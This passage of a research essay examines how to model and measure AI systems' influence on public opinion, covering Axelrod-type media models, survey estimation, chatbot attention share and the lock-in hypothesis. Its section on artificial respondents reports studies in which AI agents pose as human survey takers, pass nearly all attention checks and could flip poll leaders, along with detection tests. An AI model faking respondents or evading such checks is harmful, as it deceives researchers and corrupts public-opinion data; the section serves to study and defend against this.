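All this depends on the rule that a source can't influence people who have nothing in common with it. Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, in *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift*, replaced the probability of influence, *d*/*F*, with

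$$\frac{d+1}{F+1}$$

With ten features, a person who shares nothing with the source now has a 1 in 11 chance of copying a trait when they meet. Mazzitello and colleagues also let traits occasionally change at random. At a fairly high rate of random change, society was fragmented when the source was weak, and most people adopted the source's culture when it was strong. This is the opposite of the earlier result. They made both modifications at once, but the new copying rule alone would prevent permanent holdouts, because even without random changes the process can stop only when everyone is identical to the source.

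Mazzitello and colleagues compare their model with a Brazilian media campaign that promoted vasectomies. The number of operations at a clinic in São Paulo rose steeply during the campaign and fell afterwards, as in the simulation. This match is weak support for the model, because they chose the time scale and other parameters for the comparison, and many models would produce a rise followed by a fall.

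Which rule is more realistic probably depends on the source. The original rule roughly describes a partisan channel that opponents refuse to watch. A general-purpose chatbot that helps people with cooking and tax returns has something in common with almost everyone, so the modified rule may describe it better. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems shifted the views of people who initially disagreed with them, but those people were paid to take part.

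The structure of contacts also matters. González-Avella and colleagues found the phase with a rival majority only when some people had distant contacts, not on a regular grid. However, *Cluster size entropy in the Axelrod model of social influence* (Gandica, Charmell and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar phase on a grid for source strengths between 0.2 and 0.8.

A modeller also has to check which entropy a paper uses. Gandica and colleagues use cluster-size entropy, which measures how varied the sizes of the groups are. If each of 100 people has a culture of their own, opinion entropy is at its maximum, but cluster-size entropy is zero because every group has the same size. Cluster-size entropy is also zero when everyone agrees, and it peaks at the transition between uniformity and fragmentation. This makes it good for locating the transition but unsuitable as the cultural variable, since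 it has the same value for complete agreement and complete fragmentation. Villegas-Febres and Castillo-Felisola (2025), in *Diversity in Axelrod's social adaptation model*, conclude from a similar pattern that multiculturalism is not the same as cultural diversity, but this follows from their definition of diversity as the variety of group sizes.

### A procedure for choosing measures

Researchers who simplify agent-based models (simulations that follow every individual) make the same kind of choice. *Clustering in co-evolving opinion dynamics* describes the usual approach as keeping a few of the most important variables, with the aim of still capturing the full model's collective behaviour. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (2021) adds that researchers can usually guess suitable variables when the individuals are much alike, but less easily when they differ.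 The paper also requires the chosen variables to keep the system's long-lasting states well separated. *S* doesn't do this in Axelrod's model with a source, because it can be 0.65 whether or not the majority has the source's culture.

For a coupled model of disempowerment, a reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Match two populations on the candidate measure, keep the economy, the state and AI capability the same, and compare the outcomes.
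2. Bring a population to the same value by different routes and compare what happens next.
3. Add another measure and check whether predictions improve for data that played no part in fitting the model.
4. Keep the smallest set of measures that passes.

How a society reached its current state matters because two societies can match on a measure today while different forces act on them. In Peres and Fontanari's line of people, there are 0.48 groups per person without a source. With a source, the number rises smoothly from 0.38 to 0.66 as the source gets stronger, so at some strength it must equal 0.48 too. If that source then changes one of its traits, the people who had become identical to it will follow, while nothing will happen in the society without a source. A modeller who cares about the source's control over people would therefore have to include responsiveness, *r*, in the set of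 measures, because the number of groups per person doesn't distinguish these two societies.

A coupled model includes an equation for *dX*/*dt*, so *X* has to help predict its own future as well as the state's or the economy's. Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2011), in *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains*, use a formal condition for this called *lumpability*. In its strict form, all arrangements of individuals that give the same value of the aggregate must also give the same probabilities for its next value. *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012) reports that opinion models meet this strict condition only if everyone is equally likely to interact with everyone else.

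The simulations that Wulkow, Koltai and Schütte (2020), in *Memory-based reduced modelling and data-based estimation of opinion spreading*, carried out show how large the problem can be. Their 5,000 people hold one of three opinions and copy one another at different rates. Holders of opinion 1 tend to switch to 2, holders of 2 to 3, and holders of 3 back to 1. If everyone can meet everyone, the expected share of opinion 1 after one step is

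$$x_1 + 0.135\,x_1\,(x_3 - x_2)$$

Suppose the shares are 45%, 10% and 45%. In a fully mixed population, opinion 1 is expected to rise to 47.1% after one step. Now suppose the same people are divided into two halves that rarely meet, with shares of 80%, 10% and 10% in one half and 10%, 10% and 80% in the other. The national shares, and therefore any measure based on them, are the same as before. But opinion 1 is now expected to stay at 80% in one half and rise only to 10.9% in the other, which makes 45.5% overall, an increase of 0.5 points instead of 2.1.

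Wulkow and colleagues then tested what would improve the predictions. They fitted equations to 12 simulated runs and used them to predict eight others. In the fully mixed population, the current shares were enough. In the divided populations, adding the shares from one step earlier greatly reduced the error. Adding shares from earlier steps helped further, up to about ten steps back with two groups and nearly twenty with five. Past shares help because they narrow down what the shares inside each group could be. A modeller who can measure opinion separately in each group may not need such a long history.

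Testing on new data is essential because an extra variable nearly always improves the fit to existing data. In the fully mixed population, equations that used many past values fitted the first 12 runs slightly better but predicted the other runs slightly worse, until Wulkow and colleagues removed the smallest terms. A modeller using real data could fit a coupled model to some countries or years and predict the rest. If adding ER to the share in favour doesn't reduce the error in those predictions, the modeller should leave ER out.

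The smallest sufficient set also depends on the outcome. Together, *S* and *S_M* identify all three phases in González-Avella and colleagues' model, but they aren't enough to predict what a government that follows the median will do, since neither changes if the 80 people outside the source's group are at 0.75 instead of 0.

### When a binary share is enough

The procedure sometimes ends with a single number. In *When Simple is Enough*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) studied models in which public opinion and the environment affect each other. They compared versions in which people are either for or against protecting the environment with versions that have many more grades of opinion, usually 100. They used a climate model and a model of forest and grassland, each with two accounts of how people change their minds.

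The difference between two versions was the area between their curves over time, divided by the area under one of the curves. The climate model simulations ran to 2200, with opinion having an effect from 2017. The difference was below 15% for most parameter values and often below 10%.

The equations explain much of this success. In the climate model, emissions depend on opinion only through its average, *m̄*, which runs from −1 (no effort to cut emissions) to 1 (full effort):

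$$\text{actual emissions} = \text{potential emissions} \times \frac{1-\bar{m}}{2}$$

If positions are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the fraction on the right is the average distance from full effort, which is *D* with full effort in place of the source's position. Spread and Two camps would both produce half of potential emissions, while With the source would produce 2.5% and Against the source would produce 97.5%. The forest model also uses only the average. So in these models, polarization and diversity can affect the environment only by changing the path of average opinion.

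A binary version can still get the average wrong. If everyone is slightly in favour, at 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1, emissions are 45% of their potential, but a version that counts everyone as fully in favour puts them at zero. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues found that the binary version became less reliable when people were very open to social influence, when the forest changed very slowly, and especially near tipping points. They recommend it as a practical substitute only within limits. Their error measure doesn't directly assess differences in extreme outcomes.

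Those limits matter for disempowerment, where the main concern is whether a society passes a point after which people can't regain influence. A state, unlike the atmosphere, may also respond to things other than average opinion, such as whether hostile camps can act together.

A binary model also can't show which measure of opinion is best. If a share *p* holds the source's position at 1 and everyone else is at 0, then *S_M* is *p*, *D* is 1 − *p*, *S* is the larger of the two, ER with exponent 1 is 4*p*(1 − *p*), and entropy also depends only on *p*. Any of these measures will seem unnecessary once *p* is in the model, because a model with only two positions can't represent publics like Spread.

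## Estimating the measures from surveys

A measure that works on simulated publics is useful only if researchers can estimate it from real people's answers. To do this with a survey, they choose the questions, place the dominant source on the same scale as the answers, draw a sample, calculate the measure, and repeat the survey later. With 1,000 respondents, sampling error is often the smallest problem. Larger errors can come from where researchers place the source, how they group the answers, and who filled in the questionnaire, including whether it was a person or a program.

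### Choosing the questions

The result can depend on which questions are used. *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (Lee and Sobel, 2024) reviews decades of research on American opinion, much of it based on the same series of election surveys. Hill and Tausanovitch found no increase in the spread of opinion across 67 policy questions between 1956 and 2012. Abramowitz and Saunders found that people had become more consistently liberal or conservative across questions between 1982 and 2004, while Baldassarri and Gelman found little sign of this over a similar period. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson found no polarization except on abortion, so a modeller who had tracked only that question would have concluded that the country was polarizing.

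It therefore makes sense to settle on the list of questions before looking at any results. The answers should plausibly affect the political or economic outcome, the source should have a position on each question, and the wording should stay the same in every wave.

About half the statements should also be worded so that the source disagrees with them, because some respondents say yes to nearly everything. In an American survey of 11,114 people who had signed up to take polls online, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that 7% answered "Yes" to at least ten of 15 yes/no questions. If the source strongly agrees with every statement, a respondent who also strongly agrees with every statement has a distance of 0 and looks perfectly aligned. If the source strongly disagrees with half the statements, that respondent's average distance is 0.5.

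### Placing an AI system on the scale

A researcher can find an AI system's position, *x_M*, by asking it the survey question. The simplest method is to open a new conversation, paste in the question with its answer options, and convert the option the model picks into a number. Some providers also disclose the probability the model assigns to each option, which shows whether "agree" was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than "neutral".

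The best-known early example is OpinionQA, a 2023 dataset based on high-quality American polls. According to *Simulating Public Opinion*, the dataset's creators asked language models the poll questions and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups. The models matched these groups poorly, and telling a model to answer like a member of a group improved the match only modestly. Those models are now long out of date, but the method still works for comparing a source's opinions with those of different groups.

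Researchers also use models as "synthetic respondents" that imitate members of the public, as González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) do. The answers a model gives in character do not show what position it presents to its users. Synthetic respondents also cannot replace people in a study of diversity, because their answers can vary less than human ones (*Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*), in which case the estimated entropy would be too low.

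A language model's position can be much less stable than a newspaper's. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini name America's main military rival 300 times, each time answering as a different invented person. It named China in 86.3% of cases. When he added one sentence telling it never to be negative about China, the share fell to 11.7%, and almost all the other answers were Russia. Companies give their chatbots standing instructions that users don't see, so a source's position can change suddenly even if the model stays the same.

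Less obvious changes, such as reversing the order of the options or allowing a free reply, can also matter. Suppose an assistant picks "agree" in 70% of runs and "neutral" in 30%, for an average score of 0.675. With the options reversed, it picks "agree" in only 40% of runs, and the average falls to 0.60. This changes *D* by 0.015 in Spread but by the full 0.075 in With the source, which is many times the sampling error of a normal survey.

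A researcher should therefore ask each question many times, in several wordings and both orders, using the version of the system that ordinary people use. It also helps to record the date and report the resulting range of *D*. If the system declines to take a position, leaving the question out is better than coding the refusal as "neutral", since a refusal and a neutral answer may affect users differently.

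### Sampling error

For a random sample of *n* people, the standard errors of the source share and the distance are

$$SE(S_M) = \sqrt{\frac{S_M(1-S_M)}{n}}, \qquad SE(D) = \frac{\text{standard deviation of people's distances}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In Spread, people's distances from the source have a standard deviation of 0.35, so with 1,000 respondents the standard error of *D* is 0.35/31.6 = 0.011. The same calculation for the other measures, with approximations for entropy, *S* and ER, gives:

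| Standard error with 1,000 people | Spread | Two camps | With the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, *H* | 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.013 |
| Largest share, *S* | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Esteban–Ray, *α* = 1 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Source share, *S_M* | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Distance, *D* | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.002 |

Some of these estimates are also biased. Surveys overestimate the largest share when several positions are about equally common, because chance puts one of them ahead in the sample. In Spread, the largest share in a survey of 1,000 people would average about 0.216 instead of the true 0.20.

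Entropy has the opposite bias. The usual "plug-in" estimate, which simply puts the sample fractions into the formula, is too low by about

$$\frac{\text{number of positions}-1}{2n} = \frac{4}{2000} = 0.002$$

in nats, the unit of entropy before one divides by ln *n* (here the number of positions). This is negligible against a maximum of 1.609. But it becomes a serious problem for anyone who wants the diversity of whole worldviews. Ten questions with five answers each allow 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, combinations, and the maximum entropy is 16.1 nats. A sample of 1,000 can contain at most 1,000 different combinations, so its entropy can't exceed ln 1,000 = 6.9. A public that answered every question at random would score 43% of the maximum. Averaging the entropies of the ten separate questions avoids this, at the cost of ignoring how the answers go together. Pairs of questions are also manageable,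 since 25 combinations give a bias of only 0.012.

The difference between two waves includes sampling error from both. If each wave has a new sample of 1,000 people and the standard deviation is 0.35, the difference in *D* has a standard error of 0.016, so the two values must differ by about 0.03 to be statistically distinguishable. A real shift must be about 0.044 to have an 80% chance of being detected. Interviewing the same people in both waves lowers the 0.03 threshold to 0.017 if their answers have a correlation of 0.7. Weighting a sample to match the population usually increases the error, often by a fifth or more.

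These thresholds are high compared with the effects a modeller may be looking for. If one adult in ten has a conversation with an AI system that moves them a lasting 4 points out of 100, average opinion moves by 0.4 points, or 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting this with two separate samples would take about 59,000 people in each.

### Answer scales, careless answers and groups

*D*, variance and ER require distances between answers, but a five-point question only orders them. Entropy, *S* and *S_M* don't have this problem. Suppose everyone in one public answers "agree", while in another 70% answer "strongly agree" and 30% are neutral. If the answers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and the source is at 1, the publics' distances from the source are 0.25 and 0.15, so the second is closer. If "agree" belongs at 0.9 instead, the distances are 0.10 and 0.15, and the first is closer. Lee and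 Sobel mention one solution, a statistical model that treats the answers as sections of an underlying continuous scale and estimates the boundaries between them. A simpler check is to compare the share of people at or above each answer. If one public has at least as large a share as the other at every answer, it is at least as close to a source at the top of the scale, whatever the spacing.

Careless answers make a united public look divided. If 10% of respondents in With the source pick answers at random, entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.39, ER from 0.09 to 0.21 and *D* from 0.025 to 0.073. Someone comparing this survey with an earlier one that people answered more carefully might think consensus was breaking down.

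Interviewing the same people again a week or two later can separate some of the noise from real differences. If errors in the two interviews are unrelated, the covariance between the two sets of answers estimates the variance of people's stable opinions. In Spread the total variance is 0.125, so a correlation of 0.8 between the two sets would imply a stable variance of 0.10. Entropy has no equally simple correction.

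ER has the further difficulty that the researcher has to decide what counts as a group. With the same 100 people in Spread, reasonable choices give very different results:

| Groups used for Spread | ER, *α* = 1 |
|---|---|
| Five separate answers | 0.32 |
| Three answers: disagree (0), neutral (0.5), agree (1) | 0.70 |
| Two equal parties that divide at the midpoint (averages 0.2 and 0.8) | 0.60 |
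| Two equal parties that are each evenly spread (averages 0.5) | 0 |

Pollsters often merge answers into "agree" and "disagree", which here more than doubles measured polarization. Lee and Sobel's own index doesn't require groups. It compares the public with a hypothetical one in which everyone below a chosen centre moves to the bottom of the scale and everyone above it moves to the top, so the researcher must choose a centre instead of groups. For a conflict between parties, the groups should be the parties, although measuring hostility between them requires separate ratings.

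### Attention share from questions about news

To estimate attention share, *a*, a researcher needs each person's complete list of sources. Kennedy and Prat took these lists from a survey question that let people tick every outlet they had used for news in the past week.

Their data didn't include the time spent on each source, so they weighted all of a person's sources equally. This can greatly change the measured share of an AI assistant. If a person watches television news for 50 minutes and asks a chatbot about it for ten, the chatbot's share is 1/2 when counting sources and 1/6 when counting minutes. The survey was also online, in countries where internet access ranged from 40% of people in Malaysia to 96% in Denmark, and it left out people who reported no news use. If one person in ten follows no news, a source's share of the whole public is a tenth lower than its share in the survey.

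Published figures on reach can't replace individual answers. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026), which summarizes the latest Reuters Institute survey, reports that 54% of people get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news websites and apps. Many people belong to all three groups, but the percentages alone don't show how many.

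The same survey has the best current figures on AI assistants. YouGov carried it out with almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the Reuters Institute (2026). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that use isn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

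If people who use chatbots for news follow five sources in all, these figures give all chatbots together an attention share of roughly 0.10/5 = 0.02. The share rises to 0.023 if AI gets half, rather than a fifth, of the attention of the 1% whose main source it is. That is about a fifth of the leading news organisation's share in the average country in 2017, and several companies split it.

Chatbots' true share of attention to news might be lower still, because 18% of the keenest news followers use them, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day, and keen followers probably use more than five sources. But attention share may understate chatbots' influence. Of the people who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 33% ask whether a source is reliable, so chatbots can affect how people judge other outlets' reporting. People also see AI summaries in ordinary search results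 and ask chatbots for advice on many subjects they wouldn't call news. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered American voters in which 15% planned to get political information from chatbots, and far more were likely to encounter it through AI summaries in Google Search.

A survey meant to study disempowerment should ask where people get advice as well as news, and how many minutes they spend with each source as well as which sources they use. The answers depend on people's memory, and the Reuters Institute warns that self-reports can be too high or too low, partly because people give answers that sound good.

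### A panel for responsiveness

A researcher can't tell from any of these questions whether people follow the source. Finding out requires a panel survey, in which the same people answer the same questions repeatedly, and a source that changes its position while the panel is running. Ladd and Lenz's study of British newspapers that switched to Labour is a good model.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 panel members use a particular AI system, and that an update moves the system's position on a policy from 0.80 to 0.40. Users' average opinion falls from 0.60 to 0.52, and non-users' falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If users would otherwise have changed as much as non-users did, then

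$$r_{\text{users}} = \frac{(0.52-0.60)-(0.48-0.50)}{0.40-0.80} = \frac{-0.06}{-0.40} = 0.15$$

Users are 30% of the public, so if non-users are unaffected, the responsiveness of the whole public, *r*, is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. If opinions have a standard deviation of 0.35 and a correlation of 0.7 between waves, the 95% interval for users runs from about 0.06 to 0.24. If the system had moved by only 0.10, the interval would extend 0.37 in each direction, making the study almost useless. Waiting for a large change in the system's position, or combining many questions on which it has moved, would be better than drawing conclusions from a small change.

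The more worrying assumption is that users and non-users would have changed equally without the update. Chatbot users are more interested in news and more often at the political extremes, so a scandal or a court ruling might affect them differently. Researchers can use several earlier survey waves to check whether the two groups had been moving in parallel, which would make the comparison more credible. The company may also have changed the system in response to its users, in which case public opinion influenced the chatbot.

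People can react to an update by leaving or joining, so the researcher should classify them by what they used before the update. Users may also pass their new opinions on to friends who don't use the system, which would make the difference between the groups too small. A new version of a model usually differs from the old one in more than its position on one policy. If it is also more persuasive, a researcher using the formula would attribute the whole effect to the change of position.

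A company could remove most of these problems by releasing an update to randomly chosen users first and surveying both groups. A researcher without access to the company could randomly offer some panel members a free subscription, though this would estimate the effect of gaining a source rather than the effect of the source changing its position.

### Artificial respondents

All these estimates assume that the answers come from people. Online opt-in polls, which recruit through advertising, email lists and self-enrolment, already had trouble with humans who click through for the reward. Mercer's survey in November 2024 included questions whose true answer was certainly or almost certainly no, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had, and 18% failed at least one such question. Mercer judged about 1% of the open-ended answers to be probably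 AI-written, but he could detect only the obvious ones.

Westwood then showed that an AI agent could fake survey answers much more convincingly than a careless person. His agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks and never claimed to have done anything impossible. He also calculated that it would have taken only 10 to 52 fake answers per poll to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents.

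This proves that agents can complete surveys, but gives little evidence of how often they do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that he never tested whether an agent could remain undetected in a managed panel, where companies check devices and follow each account over time. They also criticise him for withholding his code. One of the five is employed by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it, but their objection about managed panels seems right.

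Later attempts to count agents disagree. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. The five best tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of these people and caught every commercial agent that had been given simple instructions. On seven online platforms, the tests flagged between 6% of respondents (Prolific) and 41% (Amazon's Mechanical Turk). *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint with 5,200 respondents, estimates that agents are at most 1% of respondents everywhere except Mechanical Turk, where it estimates 11% to 16%.

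Both sets of figures have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues had only 76 to 205 people per platform, and people who pasted text or looked up answers could also fail their tests. The preprint depends on a detection tool from Prolific, which also paid for the study. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objects that outsiders can't check the tool. But both studies find that Mechanical Turk is by far the worst platform, and neither finds clear evidence of many agents on Prolific. The 6% found there isn't statistically distinguishable from the rate among people tested in person. Cost may be limiting the use of agents for now. The one agent that evaded all of Zhang and colleagues' tests cost $6.23 per survey to run, and the survey paid $1.

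People who consult AI while answering are a separate problem and may be more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that they used AI, and people probably have less reason to use it for multiple-choice questions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that when people do use AI, their answers look human but carry "model-shaped distortions".

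Those distortions could look exactly like alignment with an AI source. If a fraction *ε* of answers are artificial and sit at the source's position, the survey finds

$$D_{\text{observed}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,D$$

With a true distance of 0.40 and 5% artificial answers, the measured *D* is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. If the previous wave had no artificial answers, the public appears to have moved 0.02 towards the source even though nobody has changed their mind. A researcher would probably dismiss this shift as sampling error with 1,000 people per wave, but it would be statistically significant with 5,000, because a larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the bias.

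In Against the source, the same 5% would also raise entropy from 0.20 to 0.31 and ER from 0.09 to 0.23, so a united public would seem to have gained an opposing camp. Artificial answers can also inflate responsiveness, because they move whenever the source does. If 5% of the answers from users in the panel came from the AI system, a true *r* of 0.15 among those users would be measured as 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.19.

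It is pessimistic to assume that every artificial answer matches the source's position. Westwood's agents answered in character, so in his baseline test most chose the Democratic candidate in the next presidential election, but 38% chose the Republican. Still, Zhang and colleagues found the expected bias on one question about AI. Respondents who failed their tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than others did (2.47 against 1.04). On Mechanical Turk, including the suspicious respondents raised the average from 1.22 to 2.33. Some of these respondents may have been people who use AI and sincerely approve of it.

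In Mercer's survey, removing respondents who failed questions about impossible events cut extreme yes-saying from 7% to 1%, but such questions wouldn't catch an agent like Westwood's. Asking for names and addresses and matching them to voter records raised extreme yes-saying to 12%, because many honest people refused to give their details. A panel recruited offline by random sampling is better protection, and Mercer considers such panels generally immune to bogus respondents. They cost more, but a researcher could run a few of the same questions on one as a check. If *D* falls in the opt-in survey but not in the random sample, the fall probably reflects a change in the respondents rather than in public opinion.

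### What existing surveys can supply

A modeller can estimate most of the measures that describe opinion alone from long-running surveys such as the American election studies and the European Social Survey, but these surveys provide much less of the data needed to measure influence.

| Measure | Available from existing surveys? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share in favour, largest share *S* | Yes, from almost any opinion question | Yes-saying; near-ties make *S* too high |
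| Entropy *H* of one question | Yes | Careless answers raise it |
| Joint entropy of many questions | No, at ordinary sample sizes | Far more combinations than respondents |
| Esteban–Ray index | Yes, once the researcher has chosen the groups | Results depend on the answer scale and the groups |
| Source share *S_M*, distance *D* | Partly; the researcher must put the same questions to the source | Unstable AI answers; artificial respondents |
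| Attention share *a* | Yes for news, if individual answers are available | No minutes; advice outside the news is missing |
| Responsiveness *r* | Rarely; it needs a panel with data on source use before and after a change | Other events, changes in who uses the source, small shifts in its position |

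## Estimating the measures from platforms and AI chat logs

Respondents to a survey all answer the same question, but surveys are occasional and rarely record what a source told people beforehand. Platforms and chatbot companies have a continuous record of what millions of people wrote, whom they followed and what they saw, but nobody asked these people for their opinions, so researchers have to infer them. With so much data, sampling error hardly matters, and most of the error comes from who writes, how often they write, and how researchers turn their writing into positions.

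### From posts and follows to positions

The most direct method is stance classification, in which a person or a language model reads a post and decides which position its author takes on a statement. Counting the results gives the fractions *q₁* to *q₅*. A researcher can then compute entropy and ER from these fractions, as well as the distance *D* if the same classifier also rates the source's statements.

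Like careless survey answers, classification errors make a united public look divided. Suppose 90% of people agree with a statement, 10% disagree, and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both groups. It then finds 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% agreement. On this two-position scale, entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 and ER from 0.36 to 0.59. A researcher who knows the error rates from a hand-labelled sample can undo the damage:

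$$\frac{0.82-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.90$$

Without the correction, every change in opinion also looks a fifth smaller than it is, and so does responsiveness, *r*. No correction can account for people who never post about the subject, and they are usually the majority.

Follow lists cover many of these silent users. People tend to follow politicians and media close to their own views, so whom they follow provides evidence of where they stand. The political scientist Pablo Barberá estimated a model of this kind for Twitter in 2015. In simplified form, with *xᵢ* for the person's position and *xⱼ* for the account's,

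$$\text{log-odds that } i \text{ follows } j = a_j + b_i - \gamma\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

Here *aⱼ* is the popularity of the account, *bᵢ* is how readily the person follows anyone, and *γ* is how much distance matters. If *γ* is 4 and two equally popular accounts are at 0 and 1, the odds that someone at 0.75 follows the second are *e*², or about 7.4, times the odds that they follow the first. The researcher looks for the positions that best explain who follows whom.

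The result is usually a general left–right position, which may be a poor guide to views on a question such as handing government decisions to AI. The scale also has no natural unit. If the researcher rescales positions each year to a standard deviation of 1, as is common, the variance stays at 1 however divided the public becomes. Most chatbots don't have followers in this sense, so there is no obvious way to place them on the scale.

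### Diversity of text

A third method ignores positions and measures how varied the text is. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, had a language model list the concepts mentioned or implied in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "meditation". They then arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch. Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares pairs of concepts:

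$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{\ln\left(\text{average of } n/n_{uv}\right)}{\ln n}$$

The tree contains *n* concepts, and *n_uv* is the number of concepts on the smallest branch that contains both concepts in a pair. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 1 if every pair is unrelated, 0.5 if every pair lies on a branch of 100, and 0 if everyone mentions the same concept.

Unlike ordinary entropy, this measure doesn't treat "tax" and "taxation" as entirely different ideas. But it is very sensitive to repetition. If one pair in a hundred is the same concept twice and all the others are unrelated, the average ratio is about 101 and diversity falls to 0.50. A modest number of people returning to one subject can therefore lower diversity as much as a general narrowing of interests.

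The larger limitation is that lineage diversity measures the concepts in people's messages rather than their opinions. Requests to a chatbot for arguments in favour of AI officials contain much the same concepts as requests for arguments against them. If all 100 people in each of the four test populations wrote one message about the statement, all four populations could have the same lineage diversity, although their entropy ranges from 0.20 to 1.00.

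| Method | Entropy, *H* | Esteban–Ray | Distance, *D* | Responsiveness, *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance classification | Yes, for people who post | Yes, once the researcher has chosen groups | Yes, if the classifier also rates the source | Only if the source changes and there is a comparison group |
| Follow networks | Only after grouping positions into bins | Same, and not over time if positions are rescaled | Only for sources that people follow | Poorly, because old follows persist |
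| Text diversity | No, it describes topics | No | No | No |

### The lock-in model

Qiu and colleagues use their measure to test for a feedback loop in which people and successive language models learn from each other. The lock-in hypothesis is that this loop leads a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can no longer change.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and they each get a new, noisy measurement every round. The AI system combines its own evidence with everybody's beliefs, weighting each person's belief by *λ₁*. People don't talk to one another, and each combines their own evidence with the AI system's belief, weighted by *λ₂*. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value, and lower weights discount it. Each person mistakenly treats the AI system's belief as independent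 evidence, although it already includes their own belief.

To see where the threshold comes from, suppose that each person becomes one unit more confident. In the next round the AI system becomes (*N* − 1)*λ₁* units more confident, and in the round after that each person gains another (*N* − 1)*λ₁λ₂* units, without any new evidence. The echo dies away if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1, so the threshold is

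$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

With 100 people, weights of 0.1 in each direction are exactly enough to reach the threshold. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it but with too much confidence, and at 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value. At 1.1, the influence of an early belief grows about 117-fold in 100 rounds, while new measurements arrive at a constant rate and soon have almost no effect.

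An estimate is "wrong" here if it is off by any amount, however small. With 100 people, equal weights and a product of 1.1, the final estimate is about as accurate as the average of a few thousand measurements, so its typical error is about 2% of the error in a single measurement. With weights of 0.2, which put the product at 4, this rises to about 9%. The theorem proves that people stop learning, which is worrying if circumstances change later, but it doesn't show that they end up far from the truth.

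A large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. For example, a poll of five million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If the AI system gives the public as a whole the same weight as its own evidence, (*N* − 1)*λ₁* is 1 whatever the number of users, so lock-in requires *λ₂* above 1, meaning people would have to trust the system more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data, both of which work against lock-in.

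In Qiu and colleagues' model, people's beliefs converge to the truth below the threshold and to an error above it. They don't stress this result, but it is the most important one for choosing a measure. Diversity falls in both cases, so a fall in diversity can't distinguish learning from lock-in, even in the model that motivates using diversity as a measure. The two cases differ in whether beliefs still respond to new evidence.

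### A simulation with 100 language-model agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The same model played an authority that read all 100 opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then revised their views, with instructions about how far to trust the authority. A larger model, GPT-4.1, placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. The four topics included the effect of population decline on future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier.

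On all four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one end of the scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an overall average near 0.5 and clustered around 0.9 after 200 rounds. Some agents switched sides, while others shifted to hedged statements. How often they hedged depended on the language model.

The public went from something like the Two camps test population to something like With the source, so entropy and ER both fell. But the authority had no initial position of its own and its view came from the agents, so *D* would have shrunk partly because the source adjusted to the public.

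The simulation shows that such a loop can produce consensus, but it is weak evidence about people. All the agents were copies of one model, so they probably responded to a summary more similarly than 100 humans would. They also received no new facts that could have corrected them. Qiu and colleagues list more realistic simulations, with outside evidence, as a next step.

### Concept diversity in real conversations

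To study actual users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models on a free website. Their version had 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. They removed 97,809 that looked like automated use and extracted about 5.4 million concepts. Their main analysis uses the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

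They tested two predictions. The first was that diversity falls over time. The diversity of moral and political concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they included concepts of every kind, diversity fell in both groups.

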